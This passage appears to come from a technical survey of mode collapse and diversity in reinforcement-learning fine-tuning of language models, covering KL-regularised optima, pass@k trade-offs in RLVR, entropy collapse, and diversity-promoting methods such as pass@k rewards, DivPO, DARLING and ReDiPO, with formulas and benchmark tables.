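The phrase "designed to mode collapse" is fair when rewards differ and β is small. It is misleading when all correct answers earn the same reward, because the optimum then moves probability away from wrong answers without changing the correct answers' relative probabilities. The published version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), still lists equal rewards among the settings that tend to concentrate probability on a single high-reward region. At the optimum, that happens only if the reference model is already concentrated there, an imbalance the objective doesn't correct.

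*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) takes the opposite position and offers a proof that a KL penalty prevents collapse. The proof correctly shows that the optimum gives a probability above zero to every answer that the reference model can produce, but an answer with a probability of 10^−43 will in practice never be sampled.

The formula can't explain the "1 or 2" runs. Both numbers earned the same reward, so the optimum would have kept the starting model's ratio between them, whatever the value of β. Instead, nearly every run settled on one number, and in a few runs that number was 2, which the starting model gave less often. Something in the training must have pushed these models away from the optimum.

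### Common answers grow faster

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look at how probabilities move during training. They simplify the problem by giving each outcome its own adjustable score and using plain gradient ascent on the expected reward. The log of the ratio between outcomes i and j then changes at the rate

p_i a_i − p_j a_j

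where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the model's current average reward. Two correct answers have the same advantage, which stays positive for as long as the model still makes mistakes. The more common answer gains faster because the model samples it, and therefore reinforces it, more often.

In the earlier example, the correct answers start at 0.6 and 0.3 and the single wrong answer at 0.1. Solving the equation shows that the ratio between the correct answers rises from 2 to about 4 by the time accuracy reaches 99%, and to about 10 at 99.9%. The growth slows as the mistakes disappear, so the total collapse that Sinha and colleagues call inevitable could take an extremely long time when rewards are equal.

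They also claim that the equation holds whatever KL penalty one adds, so a penalty would soften the collapse but not prevent it. But a penalty changes the objective and pulls the ratio back towards that of the reference model, so the equation describes training without a penalty, or with one too weak to matter. The Olmo 3 recipe had no KL penalty, and its reinforcement-learning stage changed diversity only slightly.

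TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn had already suspected that the update rule contributes to mode collapse (*Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, 2023). They proposed a variant in which a given reward can move the model only a fixed distance from its starting point. In their tests beyond the simplest setting, the model did not collapse, but it was unclear what it would converge to.

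Sinha and colleagues' remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each sample's reward by the fraction of the current group of samples with the same outcome. If 12 of 16 correct answers give outcome A and 4 give outcome B, the reward of 1 becomes 1/0.75 = 1.33 for each A and 1/0.25 = 4 for each B, so the total reward is 16 for each outcome. In their simplified model, training then settles on outcome probabilities proportional to the original rewards.

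They tested this with Gemma-3 4B on puzzles where a program can list every valid solution. Replacing GRPO with their method raised the share of these solutions that the trained model found from 16% to 44% on causal graphs, from 32% to 90% on block structures and from 10% to 61% on logical expressions. These gains are much larger than MARA's in chat, but the 44% on causal graphs is the best result from 15 combinations of two settings, and the other 14 ranged from 18% to 42%.

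The method needs a rule for deciding when two answers count as the same outcome. Such a rule is easy to write for a graph, but not for a story. If all sixteen stories count as different because their wording differs, they all get the same multiplier, which then does nothing to encourage variety. Variety within an outcome can also shrink. In a grid world with 35 paths to one goal and 7 to another, the model trained with this method kept reaching both goals but settled on a few paths to each.

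### A target the model cannot represent

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, offers a different explanation for the case where rewards are 0 or 1. Without a KL penalty, a model that always repeats one correct answer scores as well on the objective as a model that gives them all. With a penalty, as its weight β shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the base model with its wrong answers removed and its correct ones in their original proportions.

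Dymetman argues that a real model may be unable to represent that distribution. A model can easily repeat one correct answer, but to spread probability over all the correct answers and no others, it may have to coordinate distant tokens. When β is small, the objective rewards accuracy so heavily that training favours a narrow, accurate model over a varied one that makes more mistakes.

Dymetman's example uses sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, so 9 of the 27 are correct. The trained model chooses each token based only on the one before it, so the third token can't depend directly on the first. The most reliable way for it to produce a correct sequence is to repeat one token. At β = 0.2 it puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, and at β = 0.1 it puts 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model would give about 49% to the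 six correct sequences with a different middle token, to which the trained model gives little probability.

Dymetman points out that the same kind of model can get closer to the filtered model if training minimises the forward KL divergence from it. This differs from adding a forward-KL penalty because the target now contains only correct answers. But the resulting model is right only 39% of the time, barely better than the base model's 35%, so in this example preserving diversity means losing most of the accuracy that training was supposed to provide.

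It's unclear how often this limitation affects large language models, which can look back over everything they have written. It can't explain the "1 or 2" runs, because Qwen2.5-3B could represent both the original ratio, which it started with, and an even split, which MARA trained it to produce. Dymetman also reports that a model able to represent the filtered distribution still collapsed at small β, because the early pressure for accuracy moved it towards a single answer. Starting from a model trained with a larger β greatly reduced the problem. This suggests that the path of training affects the result even when nothing limits what the model can represent, which supports the kind of explanation Sinha and colleagues give, at least in these simple cases.

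### A temperature for whole answers

Slocum and colleagues concentrate on preference tuning, where rewards differ and the optimum itself is narrow. They split the KL penalty into two parts:

KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

The entropy H(π) is the average of −log π(y), which is high when the model spreads its probability widely. The cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) is the average of −log π_ref(y), which is high when the model gives answers that are improbable under the reference model. The standard objective weights both by β. Slocum and colleagues give entropy a separate weight, α, and maximise

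E[R(y)] + α H(π) − β H(π, π_ref)

Collecting the terms under one average, as before, gives

−α E[log π(y) − (R(y) + β log π_ref(y))/α]

so the new optimum is proportional to

π_ref(y)^(β/α) × exp(R(y)/α)

This is the standard optimum π*(y) raised to the power β/α. Applying a temperature of T means raising probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to 1, so the new objective applies a temperature of α/β to whole answers. An ordinary sampler applies its temperature to one token at a time.

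In the 80–20 example with β = 0.1, doubling α from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces the odds from about a million to one to 1,024 to one. At α = 1 they are 4 to 1, the same as among the raters. Slocum and colleagues found that quality began to fall before α reached 1 and that an intermediate value worked best. One reason may be that some disagreement among raters is noise, so a model that reproduces it also reproduces their mistakes.

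If two strings are equally probable under the reference model, whole-answer temperature never makes the worse-scoring one more probable than the better one. The combined probability of bad strings can still grow, because there are vastly more of them than good ones. Slocum and colleagues tested the method by fine-tuning Mistral-7B-Instruct on a public set of human preferences and measuring the trade-off between quality and diversity with nine pairs of measures. Their method gave a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature on all nine pairs, and beat every sampling method they tried on six. Its answers did not become mostly nonsense even at a whole-answer temperature of 11, while DPO's did at token temperatures not far above 1.

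Standard DPO did best on easy and medium mathematics problems. On the hardest school problems, the model with more varied outputs needed 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128.

### What the formulas mean for training and inference

If training solved both objectives perfectly, the standard model would already contain all the information needed to produce the more varied distribution. For a multiple-choice question, software could read each option's probability, raise it to the power β/α and rescale, with no new training. For a story, it would have to draw many answers and reweight them. In the 80–20 example at β = 0.1, the less popular answer turns up only about once in a million draws, so for stories, changing the training objective takes much less computation.

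The case for recovering diversity at inference is stronger when a program can check the answers. The filtered model is the ideal result of RLVR with a very small β, and anyone with the base model and the checker can sample from it exactly by drawing answers until one passes. This takes about three draws on average if the base model is right 35% of the time, and a hundred if it is right 1% of the time. Reinforcement learning spares later users most of this repeated sampling, but in the "1 or 2" runs it usually also removed one of the two correct answers.

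## Mathematics and code: rewarding a set of attempts

When a program can check answers, a user can run a model many times and keep an attempt that passes. Unit tests make this possible for code, and proof checkers for formal mathematics. The extra attempts help only if they differ from those that have already failed.

Suppose a base model has a 10% chance per attempt of solving each of 90 problems in a 100-problem test, and never solves the other ten. With one attempt per problem, it scores 9% on average. With 64 attempts, its chance of solving each of the 90 at least once is 1 − 0.9^64, or 99.9%, so it scores about 90%. A trained model that always solves 60 of the problems and never solves the rest scores 60% with any number of attempts, so the base model scores higher on average once both get at least 11 attempts per problem.

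### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared public RLVR models with the models they had been trained from, on mathematics, code and problems with images. In mathematics, the base models came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and had 7 to 32 billion parameters. The RLVR models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the largest base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. When the researchers trained a model themselves, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

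Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, but doesn't teach it new ones. Training on a stronger model's solutions did seem to teach new ones. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions beat the base model at every number of attempts.

They also tried a simple repair at inference, raising the RLVR model's temperature until its output had the same entropy as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Adding a small KL penalty during training left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

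### Lucky answers and longer training

Some of the base model's late successes may be luck. Answers in AIME, an American school competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one on 23% of problems. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt only if the answer is right and another language model judges the reasoning sound. The base model Qwen2.5-32B often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning, which had inflated its pass@k. Its RLVR counterpart still scored highly when several checks of the same solution all had to agree.

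Lucky guesses can't explain all of the base model's correct answers, though. Yue and colleagues read its correct answers to the GSM8K problems that were hardest for it, and for 24 of the 25 problems, at least one answer was reached by sound reasoning. They saw the same reversal in code, where a guess almost never passes every test.

Another reply is that the RLVR runs were too short. Liu and colleagues, as cited in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), argue that longer training expands what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of its base model. But more training on the same problems can have the opposite effect. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a standard training set. Between the fifth pass and the last, pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, but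 pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Yuan and colleagues still think that RLVR teaches new solutions. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, but more problems went from solved to unsolved. The checkpoint from which reinforcement learning starts may matter too. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning straight from a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32, while reinforcement learning after SFT on the same questions raised only pass@1.

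### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, checked whether the published reversals were statistically sound. Scores at neighbouring values of k come from the same samples, so two curves can appear to cross by chance. Yang retested nine public RLVR models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, at the usual limits on answer length. Only one showed both an early lead and a later loss, and only narrowly. None did after correcting for the number of tests.

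The length limits also distorted the comparison, because base models tend to write long, unfocused answers and an answer that is cut off counts as wrong. At 8,000 tokens, the limit cut off 30.6% of one base model's answers but only 12.2% of its RLVR version's.

On 1,060 new competition problems, with a limit of 32,000 tokens, two RLVR models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their starting model somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts. One was ProRL, produced by the prolonged training that Liu and colleagues recommend. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss within 128 attempts. Larger models may lose less, but the evidence is only two models of each size, trained with different recipes, which is not enough to establish that.

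Yang then trained several versions of one 1.5-billion-parameter base model and gave each up to 4,096 attempts at 3,000 problems. All four RLVR versions fell behind the base model at about 200 attempts and stayed behind, while the SFT version stayed ahead of it throughout. So the reversal does occur in at least some small models, though it comes later and is less general than it appeared in the first graphs.

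Its cause is also narrower than a general loss of variety. The starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. ProRL solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. Across the models, RLVR made hard problems easier on average, but on 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve, the trained model settled on one repeated wrong answer. When Yang gave the trained models up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to continue from, they still got most of these problems wrong. More samples from the trained model are therefore unlikely to help with these problems, but someone who still has the base model could use it for some of the attempts.

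### Entropy runs out early

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, looked at how a model becomes so certain. They tracked its entropy during training, here the average uncertainty about the next token, which is zero when the model has no doubt. Across 11 base models, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. Accuracy R and entropy H closely followed the curve

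R = −a exp(H) + b

where a and b depend on the model and the training data. When entropy reaches zero, accuracy can rise no further than b − a. For the Qwen2.5 models, the first 36 steps were enough to predict accuracy over the next 200 to within about one percentage point on average.

Entropy falls when tokens the model already favours earn above-average rewards, and rises when rare tokens do. The first effect outweighed the second throughout training, which agrees with Sinha and colleagues' equation for how common answers grow. A tiny share of tokens accounted for much of the effect. Cui and colleagues' KL-Cov method applies a KL penalty only to those tokens, at most 0.2% of the total. Average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

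These are single-attempt scores, so they are a reason to protect variety in training even for users who want only one answer. A model learns from the attempts it makes, and changing how people sample the finished model comes too late to add solutions it never tried during training.

However, high entropy is not a goal in itself. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites work by Agarwal and colleagues in which training models to lower their entropy improved performance. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement-learning runs, describes some in which low entropy accompanied useful sharpening. In another run, Clip-Cov, a method closely related to KL-Cov, brought an early gain but did not prevent a later collapse in response length. Cui and colleagues say that their curve may not be universal.

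### Paying for one success in eight

A more direct approach is to make pass@k the reward. Let p be the model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If θ stands for the model's weights, the chain rule gives

d(pass@k)/dθ = k(1 − p)^(k−1) × dp/dθ

Ordinary RLVR raises p itself, so dp/dθ has a weight of 1 for every problem. With k = 8, the weight depends on how hard the problem is:

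| Chance of success per attempt | Weight with k = 8 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5 |
| 10% | 3.8 |
| 25% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 0.06 |
| 90% | 0.0000008 |

Training on pass@8 thus puts 120 times as much weight on a problem the model solves 1% of the time as on one it solves half the time.

This reward gives no extra credit for a second correct solution to the same problem, so a model that always succeeds with one method gets full marks. The reward encourages variety where the model is unsure. Suppose method A solves 60% of a group of problems that look alike, and method B solves the other 40%. A model that always uses A scores 60% however often it tries. A model that picks a method at random each time scores 50% with one attempt and 99.6% with eight. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the loss in pass@k to this sort of uncertainty, where training on a few samples commits the model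 to the wrong option. According to the paper, such sharpening helps on easy problems, but borderline ones need entropy.

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) shows how to estimate this gradient from a batch of n attempts. In the simplest version, a correct attempt earns k/n. A wrong attempt earns k/n times the chance that k − 1 others, drawn at random from the batch, include a correct one. With 16 attempts and k = 8, a single correct attempt earns 0.5 and each wrong one earns 0.23. If nine or more are correct, any seven others must include a success, so wrong attempts also earn 0.5 and the model learns nothing from the batch. The same happens if all 16 fail, because they all earn zero.

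They trained two open models with a refined version of this estimator. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved after training for one attempt (k = 1) and for eight (k = 8). They used the easy public subset of ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles in which the solver must infer the rule from examples.

| Model and task | pass@1, k = 1 | pass@1, k = 8 | pass@16, k = 1 | pass@16, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
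| Gemma 2 9B, mathematics | 22.2 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 51.2 | 48.6 | 56.8 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, code | 37.7 | 35.8 | 61.0 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 67.4 | 63.6 | 72.8 | 79.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ARC-AGI-1 | 2.0 | 26.7 | 8.2 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.3 | 29.7 | 8.0 | 43.1 |

In mathematics and code, training for eight attempts lowered single-attempt accuracy by 1.6 to 3.8 points and raised accuracy at 16 attempts by 5 to 11 points. On the puzzles, both scores rose sharply, because ordinary training had barely started to work. Over the whole of ordinary training, Gemma found a correct solution for only 12% of the training puzzles, compared with 84% when it was trained for eight attempts.

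The loss of single-attempt accuracy may also be avoidable. Walder and Karkhanis trained one model with k = 8 for the first 1,500 steps and k = 1 after that. It matched an ordinarily trained model on pass@1 and beat it at every larger number of attempts they measured.

Yuan and colleagues went further and updated the model only on problems where all eight of its attempts had failed, because even one success in eight suggests a pass@256 of almost 100%. These updates had no correct answers to reinforce and could only make wrong ones less likely, but pass@256 still rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

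### Bonuses, targets and anchors

Other methods keep the ordinary reward and add an incentive for variety. The oldest is an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for being less certain. Walder and Karkhanis tried several strengths and reported the best, which lowered Gemma's pass@1 on mathematics by 1.4 points and raised its pass@16 by 1.4, a worse trade-off than with pass@k training. Cui and colleagues found that a weak bonus did little and a strong one made entropy explode, while the setting that kept entropy stable didn't improve accuracy.

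Song and colleagues proposed in 2025 giving the bonus to rare outcomes. In mathematics the outcome is the final answer, so if a problem has only one correct answer, any other outcome that earns the bonus is wrong. The bonus can therefore help a model stop repeating a mistake, but it can't distinguish two correct solutions that reach the same answer by different methods. Sinha and colleagues' scaling multiplies the reward instead of adding to it, so a wrong answer with a reward of zero still gets zero.

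Another group of methods changes the distribution that training pulls the model towards. DPH-RL, the method in *The Choice of Divergence*, applies penalties such as forward KL to problems that the model already solves reliably. This choice is sensible because more reward training on those problems adds almost nothing to pass@k and can still narrow the model's solutions.

DMPO, from *Beyond Mode Collapse*, approximates forward KL without a separate penalty. It samples a group of answers, builds a target in which each answer's share is proportional to its reward, and trains the model to match that target. If four of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer gets a quarter of the target. On hard optimisation problems, where many solutions are valid but few are close to the best, DMPO scored 43.9% for solution quality, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. Its mathematics results improved by 2.0%.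 These figures measure answer quality, not pass@k. The target assigns shares to samples rather than methods, so if 12 correct answers use one method and four use another, the first method gets three-quarters of the target.

Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, keep the usual reverse-KL penalty but change its reference. They multiply the reference probability of each answer by a guide function, q, so the optimal policy is proportional to

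q(y) π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β)

This has the same effect as adding β log q(y) to the reward. MARA also adds a bonus that offsets low reference probability, but only for good answers, whereas q does not depend on whether an answer is correct. In SAGE's most successful version, q is larger for answers that pass through points of high entropy, where a solution could plausibly continue in several ways.

Lee and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B after a little SFT. The scores are averages over three sets of competition-style problems.

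| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.7% | 70.8% |
| GRPO | 26.6% | 71.4% |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 25.8% | 70.1% |
| GRPO with forward KL | 26.5% | 72.7% |
| GRPO with SAGE | 28.4% | 72.9% |

Forward KL gave almost all of SAGE's gain at 256 attempts and none of its gain at one attempt. But the differences are small. One of the three sets has only 40 problems, so one problem changes the three-set average by 0.8 points. Ordinary GRPO didn't reduce pass@256 in this experiment, so there was little loss to recover. On a model that already wrote long solutions, GRPO lowered pass@64 from 77.8% to 77.1%, and SAGE recovered less than half of the loss.

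SAGE may also have changed the methods used. Proof by contradiction appeared in 3.3% of correct AIME solutions with SAGE, compared with 0.8% with GRPO. These figures are rough because they come from a keyword search.

### Several routes for an agent

An agent (a model that acts in steps) sometimes needs variety within a single attempt. If it has learned only one way to buy a laptop charger and the page it needs is down, it fails. Standard preference training compares whole successful and failed attempts, so the data doesn't include other actions that would have worked from the same point.

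Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) collect that data in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*. They return to a point in the middle of a successful attempt and use a much larger model to generate other actions. They then continue the attempt from each action to the end and record whether it succeeds. Training favours successful actions over failed ones, as DPO does, but also sets target odds between the successful ones. By default, these are the square root of the odds under the reference model, so 9 to 1 becomes 3 to 1.

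They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on two sets of game-like tasks and a simulated shop. Their method combined task success with variety among successful routes better than DPO and other diversity-aware methods trained on the same data. Agents trained with it also recovered most often when the researchers replaced one of their actions. The method produced both more success and more variety than the approaches they tested for diversifying an ordinary model at inference.

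Much of the improvement came from the new data. In one of the games, replacing ordinary comparisons with the branching data raised the success rate by 16 points, both for the paper's method and for DPO. Collecting this data requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state and a larger model to supply the alternatives. Neither is available for most tasks people give to agents.

### When only one answer counts

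Most people who ask a model a mathematics question read one answer and have no program to check it. Pass@16 is of little use to them, and a model with a higher pass@16 but a pass@1 that is 3.8 points lower would be worse for them. Sixteen attempts also cost about sixteen times as much as one. Even Yang's RLVR models with a clear reversal outperformed their starting model with up to ten attempts, so many users who have a checker would still want the trained model.

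The case for training variety into a model is stronger when doing so also improves single answers, as it did on the grid puzzles and in Cui and colleagues' experiments. It may also make long training runs more stable. Huang, Wu and colleagues (*ARMOR*, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B until its accuracy on AIME peaked. With further training, rewards kept rising but accuracy fell. KL penalties of ordinary strength only delayed the fall, and a very strong one stopped the model from improving. Adding one correct answer from the best earlier version of the model to each group of samples prevented the fall. They measured average accuracy, so the benefit applies to people who see only one answer.

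A developer can choose different values of k for different users. The schedule that starts with k = 8 and ends with k = 1 suits a general-purpose model, since it kept single-attempt accuracy in the one test reported. A company that searches for proofs or programs with an automatic checker could reasonably stop before the k = 1 stage and accept a lower pass@1. A company that has only a finished model can run some of its attempts on the base model instead, if the developer has released it.

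## Open-ended writing: training that rewards different good answers

Developers usually train models for open-ended writing with a reward model that predicts which answers people would prefer, because a program can't check whether a story is good the way it can check a proof or run a unit test. This works when one answer is clearly better. But the reward model also ranks answers that are about equally good, and training on meaningless differences in their scores can make the language model strongly favor one of them.

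### Equally good answers, unequal scores

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues looked for such gaps, starting with 37,426 short English messages that people had sent to GPT-4. GPT-4o classified 26,070 of them as allowing several good answers and 8,817 as allowing only one. Of the open-ended messages, 58% ask for creative content and 15% for ideas.

The researchers then took 50 of these queries, collected 15 model answers to each, and had 25 people rate every answer from 1 to 5. They compared the average ratings with scores from six reward models, scores from four language models prompted to act as judges, and the probabilities that 56 language models assigned to the answers. These measures matched the average ratings substantially less closely among answers that people had rated about equally good, and also less closely among answers that people disagreed about.

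Part of this drop is expected, because any two measures agree less once the large differences between items are gone. Answers that divide people also tend to have similar average ratings, since a mix of 1s and 5s averages about 3. To show that reward models do badly on these answers, we would want to know how well a second panel of 25 people predicts the first panel's ratings.

Even so, small errors in the scores matter because the standard objective strongly magnifies gaps in reward when β is small. Raters' preference for familiar text, known as typicality bias, would add to the problem.

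In the study's most vivid example of similarity between models, two Qwen models asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Schaeffer and colleagues reply that people also give identical answers to some prompts, such as completing "as busy as a". They add that Jiang and colleagues never tested a change to training, so the study offers no evidence that one would help. Other researchers have tested several changes to training.

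### Two ways to reward a rare good answer

In *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the loss function is the same as in DPO, and only the choice of training pairs changes. The method, DivPO, builds a pair as follows:

1. The model writes many answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. Answers near the top score form one pool, and answers near the bottom score form another. A setting called ρ fixes the width of each pool as a percentage of the distance between the highest and lowest scores.
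3. The most unusual answer in the top pool becomes the preferred one, and the most ordinary answer in the bottom pool becomes the rejected one.
4. DPO trains the model on this pair.

"Unusual" can mean that the model gives the answer a low probability, that the answer's words are rare in the pool, or that another language model classifies it as different.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes the reward instead. Its method, DARLING, has the model write eight answers to a prompt. A classifier trained on human labels then labels each pair of answers as the same or different in meaning. An answer's diversity score is the share of the other answers that differ from it. DARLING multiplies this score by the reward model's quality score and uses the product as the reward in a version of GRPO. Sinha and colleagues' inverse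 probability scaling needed a rule for when two outcomes are the same, and this classifier is meant to provide one for ordinary text.

Suppose a model answers "Suggest a setting for a ghost story" six times. The probabilities and quality scores below are invented, and the advantages are relative to the batch average.

| Answer | Probability | Quality | Diversity | Product | Advantage from quality alone | Advantage in DARLING |
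|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a lighthouse | 30% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| an old lighthouse | 20% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 | +0.20 | +0.04 |
| a remote lighthouse | 10% | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 | +0.10 | −0.02 |
| a night bus | 1% | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 | +0.20 | +0.36 |
| somewhere scary | 5% | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.14 |
| a Tuesday | 0.1% | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.50 | −0.34 |

Ordinary DPO on the best and worst answers would train the model to prefer "a lighthouse" to "a Tuesday". With ρ at 30%, DivPO's top pool contains every answer that scores at least 0.66, and its bottom pool contains every answer that scores at most 0.34. With the model's probability as the measure of diversity, DivPO trains the model to prefer "a night bus" to "somewhere scary". With ρ at 10%, each pool contains one answer, so DivPO uses the same pair as DPO.

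DARLING learns from all six answers. Rewarding quality alone would give the three lighthouse answers a combined advantage of 0.60 and the night bus answer 0.20. DARLING gives the lighthouse answers 0.12 and the night bus answer 0.36. One lighthouse answer becomes less likely, although its quality is above average. MARA would also favour the night bus answer, but it would push the three lighthouse wordings towards equal probability too.

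### How much more variety DivPO produces

Lanchantin and colleagues first asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and a job. It named more than 10% of these people Astrid. Over 10,000 attempts, they counted the different names, cities and jobs as a percentage of the valid outputs. The average was 24.1% for the starting model, 8.5% after DPO with fresh pairs generated during training, and 54.1% after DivPO trained in the same way. DivPO also raised the share of outputs in the required format from 45.5% to 99.8%.

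DivPO's diversity figure is 45.6 percentage points higher than DPO's and more than six times as high, though the abstract describes this as 45.6% more diversity. The researchers trained and tested on the same single prompt, so the result shows that DivPO can make responses to one prompt more varied, but not that the variety carries over to other prompts.

In their second, broader task, the model had to list five words for a story with a given title, and the test titles were new. At ρ = 30%, DivPO's lists were 74.6% more varied than DPO's but scored 6.4% lower on quality. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model contained 31 different words, and "witness" appeared 11 times. The DivPO model's lists contained 58 different words and had the same average quality score.

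The 74.6% increase in story diversity reported in the abstract was measured on lists of words rather than stories. When the researchers had the original Llama model write one-paragraph stories from the lists, the stories from the DivPO lists had 15% more distinct words than those from the DPO lists and 6% more than those from the original model's own lists. Some of the variety in the lists was lost when the model turned them into stories.

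### DARLING's gains and where they come from

Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real conversations. They also ran DivPO on the smaller model. Lanchantin worked on both methods, so the comparison is unlikely to be biased against DivPO. AlpacaEval gives the percentage of answers that a judge model prefers to a reference answer, corrected for length. EQ-Bench rates creative writing. The last column comes from NoveltyBench, which counts how many of ten answers to the same prompt are meaningfully different.

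| Model | AlpacaEval | EQ-Bench | Distinct answers in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before training | 31.9 | 636 | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7 | 659 | 2.08 |
| DivPO | 43.5 | 639 | 4.34 |
| DARLING | 55.2 | 905 | 5.49 |
| Llama 70B, before training | 44.6 | 737 | 2.95 |
| GRPO | 73.3 | 1,261 | 2.31 |
| DARLING | 80.4 | 1,531 | 4.26 |

DivPO limited the collapse but didn't prevent it. DARLING kept the smaller model's variety, added to the larger one's, and scored highest for quality. A variant of GRPO that gives larger rewards to unlikely strings reached only 3.53 distinct answers on the smaller model, so grouping answers by meaning seems to help.

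Li and colleagues conclude that rewarding diversity makes the model explore more, which improves its answers. Their ablations weaken this conclusion for writing. DARLING also drops a step in GRPO that divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group, which can magnify noise in a reward model's scores. Dropping this step from plain GRPO raised the smaller model's AlpacaEval score from 48.7 to 52.6, and adding the diversity reward raised it to 55.2. On the ArenaHard benchmark's creative-writing prompts, the same two changes raised the score from 61.1 to 68.1 and then to 68.8, so almost all of that gain came from dropping the step.

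The variety did depend on the diversity reward, since GRPO without it gave only 2.28 distinct answers. But the test favours DARLING because Li and colleagues trained their classifier on the same human labels as NoveltyBench's classifier. The model's training reward was therefore nearly the same as the final measure.

The evidence for better exploration is stronger in mathematics, where a program checked the answers. On a 4-billion-parameter model, DARLING used a classifier for solution methods and beat GRPO by 3.5 points at one attempt and 7.6 points at 128. On a 14-billion-parameter model, it led by 1.9 and 10.2 points.

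One of Li and colleagues' examples shows both the benefit and a possible drawback. A user asks for a single shop to check first for a leather wallet, without the reasoning. The original 70B model's four answers were all "Amazon". The DARLING version's answers were Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, but each came with a long list of reasons despite the user's request.

### Other rewards for being different

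*Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) keeps the usual training pairs but makes the model learn more from stories that differ strongly from others written for the same prompt. According to The Decoder's *midjourney develops new method to improve llms creative writing range*, this made texts 23% more diverse and lowered a quality score based on Reddit data by 5%. Given the prompt "Why are you shaking, my love? You're king now," GPT-4o mostly wrote about nervous new rulers, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained this way wrote about bear princes and an underwater haunting.

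DQO, from *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, scores the group of answers together. It puts the similarities between their embeddings in a matrix and computes the determinant, which grows with the volume the embeddings span. For two answers with similarity s, a standard matrix of this kind has determinant 1 − s², which is 0.51 when s is 0.7, 0.10 when s is 0.95, and zero when the second answer is a copy of the first.

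### Bringing back answers from the base model

These methods can only reinforce answers already in the training batch. If a model suggests a night bus 1% of the time, a batch of eight answers has an 8% chance of including one, and a batch of 100 has a 63% chance. *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (Samuel, Chang and Iyyer, 2026) therefore gets the missing answers from the base model.

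They give the example of a post-trained Qwen3-4B that was asked ten times to invent a monster for a game set underground. Every time it described the translucent spirit of a lost child, with names such as Hollow Echo and Glimmerwraith. A base model offers more kinds of monster, but its answers may ignore the instructions or be unsafe. Their method, ReDiPO, turns them into usable training data:

1. The base model and its post-trained version each write 16 answers to a prompt.
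2. The post-trained model rewrites each base answer in its own style, keeping the idea.
3. A judge model removes unsafe answers, and a reward model removes those that score well below the post-trained model's average.
4. Each remaining answer gets a diversity score, which is one minus its similarity to the most similar other answer.
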